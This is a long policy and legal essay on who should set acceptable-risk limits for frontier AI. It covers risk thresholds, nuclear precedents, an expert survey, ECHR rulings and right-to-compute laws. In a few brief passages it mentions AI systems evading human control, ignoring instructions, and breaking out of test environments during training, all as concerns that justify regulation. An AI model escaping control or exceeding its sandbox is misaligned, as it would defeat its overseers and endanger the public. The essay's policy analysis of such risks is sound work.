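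Analysts also need a baseline. For a danger that exists without AI, such as a cyberattack, they usually try to estimate how much risk a new model adds. A company could assume that its rivals will release similar models anyway, and find that its own adds almost nothing. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Measuring only the added risk can also hide a gradual increase. If ten models in a row each add a risk of 1 in 20,000, each stays within a limit of 1 in 10,000 on added risk, but together they add 1 in 2,000.

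Clause (c) also limits the chance of a catastrophe only within a year, but a group might need several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help. An estimate covering only that year would leave out most of the danger.

The distinction is still useful despite these difficulties. Once a law specifies which harms count, over what period, against what baseline and with what allowance for error, analysts have far less room to make their own value judgments. A legislature that sets only the figure of 1 in 10,000 leaves much of the decision to whoever produces the estimate, because a company that cannot change the limit can still change its assumptions.

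### The same risk in two forms

In 1981 Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power plants to the level people normally accept in everyday life, which he put at about one death a year per 10,000 people. He set a stricter target for plant design of one death a year per 100 million people. In a country of 50 million, the limit would allow 5,000 deaths a year and the design target one death every two years.

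An AI system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone in that country would also cause an expected 5,000 deaths a year.

| | Starr's ceiling, fully used | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Most likely number of deaths in a century | About 500,000 | None |
| Chance of losing the whole population within a century | Practically none | About 1 in 100 |

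A citizen who cares only about her own safety has no reason to prefer one risk over the other. Another might prefer the AI system, because it would very probably kill nobody, while half a million people would almost certainly die under Starr's ceiling. A third might think the system far worse, because it could end the country and prevent every later generation from living there. All three accept the numbers in the table, so more measurement would not resolve their disagreement.

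Regulators can express a view on such choices with a frequency-severity curve, a line on a graph that separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths in a single accident, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents that kill at least that many people may happen. If a society cares only about expected deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. A steeper line gives extra weight to large accidents. The limit for the Dutch nuclear industry, which Koessler and colleagues cite, requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times as rare.

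| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance if only expected deaths matter | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Accident data can't show that the Dutch slope is correct, because the slope is a judgment about how much worse one large accident is than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total.

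Clause (c) has no slope because it sets the same limit for catastrophes of every size. For an accident that kills 50, the Dutch formula gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million, which is 250 times stricter than clause (c)'s. But a legislature could not just copy the formula, because for 50 million deaths it gives a limit of about 1 in 2.5 billion billion, and no test could show that a frontier model met it. In practice the law would forbid any model with a credible chance of killing everyone, much as maximin would. A legislature might want that result, but it should choose it openly rather than arrive at it by adopting a formula written for reactors.

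### How other industries got their numbers

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly governed themselves.

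Agencies have chosen their levels of acceptable risk less systematically than the precise figures suggest. Koessler and colleagues identify three methods: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and comparing costs with benefits. Copying seems to be the most common. Many regulators have ended up with the same limit on an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British regulators of the transport of dangerous substances accept a yearly chance of 1 in a million, while Swiss regulators of tunnels and fixed installations accept only 1 in 100 billion. Differences in the benefits of these activities seem unlikely to explain a factor of 100,000.

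In deciding how much risk to accept, the American nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor, while British officials considered the risks of ordinary activities such as driving. According to Behrens and Özcan, the American regulator requires operators to keep the chance of reactor failure below 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The British regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth.

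The figure of 1 in 10,000 appears in the American and British rules, in Starr's proposal and in clause (c), but it doesn't always refer to the same harm. Starr and the British regulator applied it to one person's death. The American regulator applies it to a reactor failure, which might injure nobody, and clause (c) applies it to a catastrophe as the bill defines it. A company that defended clause (c) as "the nuclear standard" would be comparing different harms.

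American aviation guidance from 1988 limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. Maritime regulators later used aviation's statistics to work out how much benefit could justify one expected death, and measured that benefit by company revenue. Measuring benefit by revenue would work badly for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than it earns for the company whose model helped make it.

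Drug regulators weigh each product's benefits against its dangers, so they can approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no single use whose benefits regulators could weigh against its dangers.

Few legislatures, if any, seem to have voted on any of these numbers. The examples in Koessler and colleagues' paper come mostly from agencies and international bodies, with one from a private standards association. Khlaaf and Myers West say that elected representatives took part in the broad deliberation behind past American thresholds, but they don't name a vote on a figure. Britain comes closest, because its rule that operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable goes back to a 1974 Act of Parliament, but officials supplied the numbers. Requiring the legislature itself to vote on 1 in 10,000 would therefore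 go further than was usual in these industries. The precedents give even less support to letting a company choose its own limit.

One good reason to ask for more is that safety rules have often followed accidents. Behrens and Özcan mention that the United States first introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures. No one could make rules after human extinction, so the public debate has to come first.

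### Who specialists think should choose

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds for AI. Their main reason is that companies have too little incentive to protect outsiders whom frontier AI could harm. This is a good argument against letting companies choose the thresholds, but a weaker one for choosing a regulator over an elected legislature. Voters would also want to know who could dismiss the regulator.

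Raman and colleagues argue that states should set the tolerable level of risk and require developers to prove that their models stay within it. They point out that attitudes to risk differ between countries, and that a rich country may be able to withstand damage that would be catastrophic for a poor one. They also cite an earlier survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Their list of intolerable risks is wider than the test bill's and includes large-scale discrimination and misinformation.

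They also hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. This rule depends on how they define "intolerable", and their definition leaves much to judgement. For biological and similar weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than existing sources, where "substantial" means something more than detectable. Two evaluators could agree that a model makes an attacker 20 per cent more likely to succeed and still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

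The most detailed evidence of expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative. The researchers invited 379 specialists in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Of the participants who stated their sector, between a fifth and just over a quarter came from each of universities, the public sector, companies and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 participants answered each part of the question about who should set thresholds.

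| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

The score for companies alone was the lowest for any of the 98 statements. Participants also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

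Participants were less sure how to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Expert opinion, figures from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each scored about 0.6. Starr's method, which infers acceptable risk from everyday behaviour, scored −0.02. The proposal that crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release received a mean score of exactly zero, mainly because current risk estimates are so unreliable. The idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold scored 0.5 among participants from companies and 1.33 among the others.

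Schuett and colleagues did not offer an elected legislature as a separate option, so the low score for "governments alone" doesn't show what specialists think of a parliamentary vote. Waldron's question about judges also applies to a panel, because its members do not represent citizens equally and someone has to choose them. Participants wanted more input from academic and research institutions (1.43) than from the public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks technical knowledge. That worry is reasonable about estimates, but it is much less relevant to the choice between Starr's ceiling and the AI system, because making that choice requires no knowledge of machine learning. It also matters that the participants were specialists, many of whom might expect to sit on such panels or advise them.

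Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of extinction to take over the choice of how much risk is acceptable, which belongs to democratic institutions. This criticism is persuasive where companies set their own limits, but it does not fit everyone who works on AI safety. Koessler and colleagues, for example, worry about loss of control over AI and still want regulators to decide.

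*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a later review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), sorts unsolved problems into three groups: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, conflict with established risk management, and failure to apply accepted methods. A disagreement about how many deaths are too many does not fit well into any of them, because people can agree on the science and follow the standard procedure correctly yet still want different limits. In the standard procedure, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the choice of criteria comes at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks. This order helps because a company that has to state its limit first cannot wait for the results and then choose a limit that makes them acceptable.

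### What the EU's Code of Practice leaves to companies

The European Union's AI Act requires measures against the most serious risks of general-purpose models to be proportionate to the severity and probability of those risks, but it sets no maximum probability. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds some detail. Raman and colleagues quote its second draft, from December 2024, under which a company would state when it would halt a model's development or deployment because it could not keep the risk below an unacceptable level. The final Code, published in 2025, likewise has each company write and justify its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

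Companies could therefore sign the same Code and accept very different levels of risk. One might refuse to release any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, while another might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance. A third might name no probability and rely on capability thresholds.

One argument for this arrangement is that neither companies nor governments can estimate the risks well alone. Companies know most about what their models can do and how people use them, but governments have the intelligence reports on how many groups want to misuse a model and how capable those groups are. The arrangement also allows faster changes, because a company can revise its criteria in weeks, whereas a legislature may take years. A figure enacted too early could commit everyone to a mistake. A precise legal limit might also look more scientific than it is, since nobody can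 estimate the risks reliably.

But a company earns money from a release while other people bear part of the risk. Writing the criteria down in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but a company that is allowed to set its own criteria can usually change them when a rival gets ahead. Even a careful and honest company also has no authority to decide for the public whether 5,000 deaths a year are better or worse than a 1 in 10,000 chance of everyone dying.

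Companies' knowledge and speed are good reasons for them to produce risk estimates and propose capability thresholds, but not for them to decide how much danger other people must accept. Estimates also involve value judgments, so a public body would have to set the baseline, the period and the allowance for error as well as the risk limit, and independent assessors would have to check the results. Participants in the Oxford survey preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to the companies (0.79) for such checks.

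Until estimates improve, a public limit could be used more modestly, to trigger a regulator's review. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose estimate exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its regulator, which could then order more tests or veto the release. A company could avoid this by producing a low estimate, so the regulator would need enough staff and access to make its own.

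## Rights that courts enforce for and against regulation

If a legislature refuses to limit the risk from frontier AI, people who want protection can argue in court that the state is violating their right to life. If it sets a limit that AI companies consider unbearable, a company can argue that the limit violates its rights to property or free speech. Where courts accept both arguments, the law sets a minimum and a maximum for regulation, and the legislature chooses a level between them.

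Courts differ on whether the state must protect people from harm by private parties. The United States Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally gives people no right to state protection from private violence. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 states, has long held that a state must take steps to protect life, including from private parties.

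### A duty to regulate dangerous activities

In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived in a slum beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger almost two years earlier. In *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. According to E-Law Resources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, the state's duty to protect life covers any activity that may endanger it, including dangerous industries. The state's first task is to create laws and administrative bodies that effectively deter threats to life.

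The court said such laws must govern the licensing, operation, security and supervision of the activity, and oblige the people in charge to take practical precautions. The public must be able to get information about the danger. Officials whose serious negligence causes deaths must face real consequences, but the Turkish courts had only given two mayors suspended fines worth about ten euros each. The judges accepted that a state has limited resources and must set priorities, but they thought Turkey could have afforded a system to extract the gas.

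By this standard, the test bill has two weaknesses. It contains no penalties, so a company that broke the limit in clause (c) might go unpunished unless some other law applied. Clause (b) also would not cover a disaster on the scale of the Istanbul explosion, whose 39 deaths are below its threshold. A state could fill both gaps with its general criminal and safety laws, but it would have to make sure they applied to AI companies.

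It is less certain that the court would treat frontier AI as a dangerous activity. The Turkish authorities had a specific warning about a specific site. A government would be in a similar position if it ignored a test showing that one company's model could guide novices through making a pathogen. It would have a better defence if what it ignored was a survey of researchers' opinions about future systems.

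### Less freedom over aims than over means

Twenty years later the court applied a duty to protect to climate change, a danger that has no single site. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about the problem, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the court ruled for the association by 16 votes to 1, as JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024) reports. It held that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, includes a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* notes that the court did not rule on the right to life.

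The court usually leaves national authorities some freedom in deciding how to respect a right, which it calls their margin of appreciation. In the Swiss case it held that states have a reduced margin over their commitment to fighting climate change and the aims they set, but a wide margin over how they reach those aims. A government must therefore have a serious target for cutting emissions, but may choose among measures such as a carbon tax, subsidies for heat pumps and a ban on petrol cars.

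The court required Switzerland to set a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, adopt intermediate targets, update them on the best available evidence and show whether it was meeting them. Even over aims, it did not choose a figure for the state. Switzerland had missed earlier targets and had not worked out how much more it could emit. Eckes, in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, describes the result as a duty to quantify the state's fair share.

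The split gives the legislature a wide choice over clause (a) of the test bill, because the amount of training computation is only a way of finding dangerous models. The definition of a catastrophe in clause (b) is closer to an aim, as is the limit in clause (c), which expresses how much danger the state will accept. A court that followed the Swiss ruling could fault a legislature for never deciding on an acceptable level of risk. It could also demand a good explanation if the legislature relaxed the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. But it would have no basis for preferring 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000.

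Clause (d), which bans unapproved self-improvement, is harder to classify. If the ban exists to prevent mass death, it is a means, and the legislature could replace it with tighter security or better testing. If it exists to keep people in control of their government, human approval is part of the aim, and a court might look more closely at a law that removed the approval requirement. The same words in a statute can therefore get strict or lenient review depending on the purpose a court attributes to them.

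The court's reasons for reducing the margin don't transfer easily to AI. It relied on the gravity of climate change, general agreement about what was at stake, and states' existing commitments to carbon neutrality. AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of extinction, and no treaty commits European states to a maximum level of AI risk. If the court followed the same reasoning, it would leave legislatures more freedom over the aims of AI law than over climate targets.

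Bringing a case before a catastrophe might also be difficult. The court let the Swiss association sue but rejected the complaints of four individual women, who had not shown that climate change affected them with exceptional intensity. If frontier AI endangers everyone alike, hardly any individual could show that it affects them exceptionally. An association might have a better chance, although the court tied its more lenient rule on associations to the special features of climate change.

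The ruling also conflicts with Waldron's view of who should settle disagreements about rights. Swiss voters had rejected a stricter emissions law in a 2021 referendum. The judges anticipated this sort of objection, writing that "democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" in disregard of the rule of law. Eckes argues that the ruling strengthened democratic debate, partly because it helps associations take part and requires governments to state figures. Voters can judge a government more easily once it has published a target, but Waldron could reply that the Swiss disagreed about whether their climate policy violated anyone's rights, and that 17 judges settled the question for them.

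The judges had less power than this suggests, because they cannot strike down a Swiss law. In August 2024 the Swiss government criticised the ruling and claimed its climate policy already met the requirements, as International IDEA reports, but it kept taking part in the process that supervises compliance. A similar ruling on AI would put pressure on a government and give its opponents an argument, but the legislature would still have to write the law.

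### What a British parliamentary committee asked for

Legislators can also make claims about rights without waiting for a court. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of the British Parliament, checks whether government bills respect human rights. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It concentrated on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. Its examples included prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause.

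The committee's proposals go well beyond these examples. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wants the law to ban developing very powerful systems that may be able to evade effective human control, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new models to the AI Security Institute, a government body that now tests models only with the companies' consent. The new regulator could block a launch or order a product off the market.

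The rights the committee stressed don't explain all of this. A system could treat everyone equally, respect their privacy and explain its decisions, and still escape human control. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the report also relies on the danger that AI systems ignore instructions and spread harm beyond human control, with an OpenAI security incident of July 2026 as evidence. The duty to protect life in *Öneryıldız* would be a stronger legal basis for prior approval and giving the institute statutory powers, since that judgment expressly concerns licensing and supervision. The judgment gives less support to a complete ban on development, because the court lets states choose their precautions.

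Some witnesses and commentators on the report were less convinced that the law needs replacing. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, told the committee that the challenges to privacy were not insurmountable under existing legislation. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator might not know enough about industries such as health care and legal services. Their objection is stronger for hospital software than for frontier models, whose worst dangers aren't specific to any one industry.

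In the government's first, cautious reaction, a spokesperson acknowledged that AI brought opportunities and risks and pointed to the resources of the UK's security institute, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The formal reply was due by 14 November 2026, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The committee can publish its case and question ministers, but it can't compel the government to introduce a bill.

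### Montana's right to compute

Several American legislators have proposed a right that protects people who own and use computers from regulation. In April 2025, Montana became the first state to enact one, according to State Policy Network's *Right to compute explained*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources", which include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. Any government action that restricts their lawful use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

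The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
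- preventing nuisances, such as excessive noise, from data centres

The list doesn't mention mass death or loss of control over AI, but it isn't exhaustive, so a court could add them. The Act's preamble also acknowledges that some technology leaders fear a high risk to public health and safety.

Other parts of the wording may weaken the right. The main provision covers restrictions on lawful use that infringe citizens' rights to property and free expression, so a company might have to prove an infringement before the state had to justify anything. The section on legislative intent, by contrast, applies the test to any restriction. The word "lawful" also makes the right circular. If the legislature makes unlicensed training a crime, a prosecutor could argue that it is no longer a lawful purpose. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would leave the right with almost nothing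 to protect.

The Act also regulates AI in a small way, by requiring anyone who uses certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy, but only after deploying the system. The bill's original title referred to shutdown capabilities, which legislators replaced with the risk management policy. The duty also excludes chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content, so it would do little to control a frontier model that someone used through a chat interface to help run a power station.

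A more basic limit is that the Act is an ordinary statute, although the legislature presented the right as part of the state constitution's protection of property and expression. A later legislature could enact a strict frontier AI law that contradicted the Act, and courts normally apply the newer statute. The Act would bind that legislature only if Montana's courts agreed that the constitution itself contains a right to compute. Until then, it restrains agencies and local governments far more than it restrains the legislature.

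### The proposals in New Hampshire

New Hampshire considered a right to compute both as a statute and as part of its constitution. The bill (New Hampshire General Court, *HB1124 (2026) Detail*, 2026) copied most of Montana's test and added the right to privacy. It also copied the exception that recognizes risk management policies at AI-controlled infrastructure as a reason for regulating, but left out the duty to write such policies.

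The New Hampshire House of Representatives passed HB 1124 by voice vote on 11 March 2026. The Senate referred it to interim study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Of the 108 people and groups who submitted testimony, 96 opposed the bill, according to NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026). The count suggests that the bill had few active supporters outside the legislature, although people who testify are not a representative sample of the public.

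The constitutional amendment would have been much harder for later legislators to avoid. Its text, in the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025), said that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed" and prohibited restrictions that "unreasonably burden" it. Judges would have had to reconcile the first phrase, which sounds absolute, with the second, which allows reasonable burdens. The amendment needed approval from two-thirds of those voting on the question in November 2026, but it never reached voters. A House committee recommended against it by 17 votes to 0, and the full House rejected it on 7 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025).

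The amendment failed two months before the House passed the bill, which may show that legislators were more willing to support the idea in a form they could later repeal. Ohio is also considering a statute, and a House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025).

### A training licence under strict scrutiny

Montana's test closely follows strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard American courts apply to laws that restrict fundamental rights. Courts instead apply rational-basis review to most economic laws, upholding a law if they can think of any legitimate purpose it might reasonably serve. The choice between these standards often decides the case.

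Suppose a state agency requires companies to get a licence before starting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and grants licences only to companies that can show adequate safeguards. The rule would almost certainly survive rational-basis review, since it might prevent a disaster. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to show first that the rule serves a compelling interest, and then that it is narrowly tailored to that interest.

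Strict scrutiny would first require a compelling interest. Preventing mass death is as strong an interest as a government can have, but courts also ask whether the problem is real. When the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it said that the state carried the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The evidence about the dangers of frontier AI is similarly ambiguous. Strict scrutiny therefore comes close to reversing the precautionary principle, which lets a government act before anyone can prove the danger. A court might accept weaker proof when the feared harm is thousands of deaths, but the test does not require this.

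The state would next have to show that the licence is necessary, which depends on the danger it is supposed to prevent.

| Danger | Less restrictive measure | Is a licence to train still necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Users misuse a released model | Tests and safeguards before release | Probably not |
| Thieves steal the model | Security standards with inspections | Perhaps, if breaches are hard to detect in time |
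| The model escapes control during training | None that applies only after training | Probably, if the danger is real |
| The company can't compensate victims | Compulsory insurance | Not for small accidents; insurance could hardly cover mass death |

A state that justified its licensing rule with examples of deadly advice from chatbots would probably lose, because it could test finished models before release instead. Its case would be stronger with evidence that models had broken out of their test environments during training. The agency would have to base its defense on that evidence, even if legislators had voted for licensing mainly because they feared misuse.

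Finally, the rule has to be narrowly tailored. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations might cover a large, harmless weather model, while a smaller but better designed model could be dangerous without needing a licence. The state could improve the fit by exempting narrow systems and adding a capability test. If it also added the revenue test from clause (a), which exempts smaller firms however dangerous their models are, a judge might doubt that the state was serious about the danger. Dropping the revenue test would address that doubt, but it would burden the small firms that supporters of the right to compute want to protect.

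Whether a court upholds a licensing rule could depend on the standard of proof. If a company had to prove that its yearly risk of catastrophe was below 1 in 10,000, perhaps no company could ever do so, and a court would be right to treat the rule as a ban. A rule that listed specific tests and security measures, set a deadline for the agency's answer and allowed a quick appeal would have a much better chance. Under *Öneryıldız*, licensing is an ordinary part of protecting life from dangerous activities, whereas under Montana's test a state would have to prove that no milder measure would work. A carefully drafted licensing rule might satisfy both standards, but legislators in a country that adopted both would have few options.

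### Disclosure laws and free speech

The First Amendment to the federal constitution also gives American companies a right to free speech that no state legislature can repeal, and courts have held that this includes a right not to speak. That puts transparency laws at risk, although many regulators regard them as the mildest kind of AI law. For example, a company could object that California, by requiring it to publish how it defines its danger thresholds, forces it to take a public position on a disputed question.

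A court's decision on a disclosure requirement depends largely on whether it sees the disclosure as fact or opinion. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require that lawyers' advertisements include factual and uncontroversial information about their terms, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient rule to California's requirement that pregnancy centres opposed to abortion provide notices about it.

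Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, are closer to AI regulation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a law that made large social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that these reports probably required companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, so it applied strict scrutiny and found that the provisions would probably fail that test. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a duty to assess the risk that online services would expose children to harmful content. Companies had to give those assessments only to the state, on request, so a disclosure law may fail even if the reports are kept confidential.

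An AI company could argue that "catastrophic risk" is as contested as "disinformation", and that a legislature should not make it describe its product as a possible cause of mass death. The state could answer that the California laws made companies evaluate what other people write and read, while a safety report describes the company's own product. The state's answer seems stronger for dangers such as theft of a model or escape from a test environment, which don't involve anyone's opinions. It is weaker for a chatbot's harmful answers, because the danger comes from the information the model communicates.

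Legislators should consider the distinction between facts and opinions when drafting such laws. A duty to publish the amount of computation used in training, the results of named tests or the number of security incidents requires mostly facts. A duty to publish an estimated probability of catastrophe comes closer to compelled opinion, because the estimate rests partly on value judgments. Clause (c) cannot work without such estimates. A state could defend requiring them as part of the evidence a company must provide before doing something dangerous, much as a drug maker must give a regulator its analysis of side effects. None of the four cases concerned a safety report on a frontier model, so a court could plausibly rule either way.

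### Who should have to prove the case

The right to compute is mainly a proposal about the burden of proof. In Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that under such a right digital innovators "are innocent until proven guilty". Morabito (2026), in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, makes a similar argument on behalf of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which wrote the model law behind several of these bills. He counts more than 2,000 state bills on AI and automation since 2022 and thinks complying with the resulting laws will hurt small businesses most. He adds that government could still regulate fraud and other harmful conduct.

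*The Right to Compute* also objects that, under rational-basis review, a legislature can pass a law without any evidence and a judge may then uphold it for a reason that no legislator considered. This is a fair criticism of a law that, for instance, stopped adults from using AI to draft their own legal letters, because people who lose a useful tool deserve better than a hypothetical reason. Keith Ammon, the sponsor of the New Hampshire proposals, goes further in Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. He compares combinations of logic gates, the basic components of computers, with combinations of letters, which the government may not restrict without a very good reason. But computers also control machines and write software that acts on its own, and a state may regulate what a factory does even though its engineers designed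 it with letters and numbers.

The presumption of innocence is a poor model for catastrophic risk. A court can wait for proof before it punishes a burglar, because the burglary has already happened. If a state must wait for comparable proof that a model could kill thousands of people, the clearest evidence may be the deaths themselves. It would also be odd to require the state to prove its case with information that companies hold while making that information hard to obtain.

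Supporters could answer that a burden of proof doesn't require certainty, and that tests and near misses count as evidence. They could add that a government with no burden of proof might use fears of remote dangers to protect established companies. Ammon told Pluribus News that he didn't want three giant companies to control AI. A sensible compromise would vary the burden with the danger and the restriction. The state might have to justify any limit on ordinary use, while a company would have to justify a training run that independent evaluators considered capable of causing mass death.

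Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* reports critics' concern that such laws could mostly benefit large corporations by limiting what states and local governments can do about AI projects. A constitutional right is usually most valuable to unpopular people whom a majority wants to silence or punish. But Montana's four examples of compelling interests cover things that most voters already want to regulate, and its right to compute restrains towns and agencies, such as a town that wants to limit a data centre, better than it restrains a state legislature that wants to punish an unpopular programmer.

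The fact that large companies would benefit from a right to compute isn't a decisive objection to it. Free speech protects large newspapers as well as people with home-made signs, and a small developer who releases open models might need the right more than OpenAI does. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) defends the bill as a way for innovators to seek redress when rules become too burdensome. But large companies can better afford the lawsuits, and Ely's argument that courts should protect minorities excluded from the political process doesn't apply to them.

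Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Pluribus News that polls show overwhelming support for some AI rules. This answers a claim that the public opposes regulation, and it would persuade Waldron more than it would Thierer. But it doesn't show that a right against regulation is mistaken, since rights exist partly to limit what popular majorities can do.

A narrower right could address the best arguments on both sides by protecting an individual's use of computers and of models already available to the public, while leaving training runs above 10²⁶ operations to ordinary law. New Hampshire's failed amendment moved in this direction by mentioning only individuals, although its protection of devices and networks might still have covered much of the industry. The narrower right would disappoint Steve Cobb, who suggested the amendment to Ammon and told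 Pluribus News that he was particularly concerned about SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on frontier models.

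## Writing AI clauses into constitutions

An ordinary majority can repeal Montana's right to compute, a weakness it shares with clause (e) of the test bill. Anyone who wants a rule on AI to outlast the next election therefore has a reason to put it in a constitution. In 2026, politicians in Greece, Minnesota and the European Parliament proposed doing this.

Entrenchment comes in degrees, from rules that are slightly harder to change than a statute to rules that no legal procedure can change.

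| Rule | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | One vote by an ordinary majority |
| The ban in clause (d) of the test bill | Two-thirds of the legislature, or an ordinary majority that first repeals clause (e) |
| Minnesota's constitution | A proposal by the legislature, then yes votes from more than half of everyone taking part in the election |
| New Hampshire's constitution | A proposal by the legislature, then two-thirds of those voting on the question |
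| Most of the Greek constitution | Two successive parliaments, one of which must agree by three-fifths |
| The core of the Greek constitution | No lawful procedure exists |

Minnesota's rule is stricter than it looks because leaving the question blank counts as voting no. If 3 million people voted in an election, and 1.45 million voted yes on an amendment, 1.2 million voted no and 350,000 skipped the question, the amendment would fail. CBS News reports that amendments there have often failed despite getting more yes votes than no votes.

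Article 110 of the Greek constitution, as given in Constitute Project's *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019*, prohibits revising some provisions, including those on the parliamentary republic, equality before the law and personal liberty. After completing one revision, parliament must wait five years before making another.

### Why a majority might bind itself

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argued that someone who expects to give in to temptation can act rationally by removing the option in advance. A legislature might expect to be tempted to lift the ban in clause (d). Suppose a company announces that a foreign rival is three months from building a self-improving system, and asks parliament to lift the ban within a week. Members couldn't check the claim in time, and many would fear being blamed for keeping the ban if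 the claim proved true. If lifting the ban required votes in two successive parliaments, they would have to wait for an election, and by then they might know whether the rival had built anything.

The American political theorist Stephen Holmes gave a different defence in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrict speakers but also let them say things they otherwise couldn't. A parliament that had to reargue each year how to count votes would have little time to pass laws. This is a strong argument for entrenching procedures, such as a rule on who may amend an AI law, but a much weaker one for entrenching a number or a ban.

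Entrenchment also helps whoever gets a rule into the constitution first. It would make it harder for AI companies to remove a ban, but just as hard for the public to remove a right that favoured the companies.

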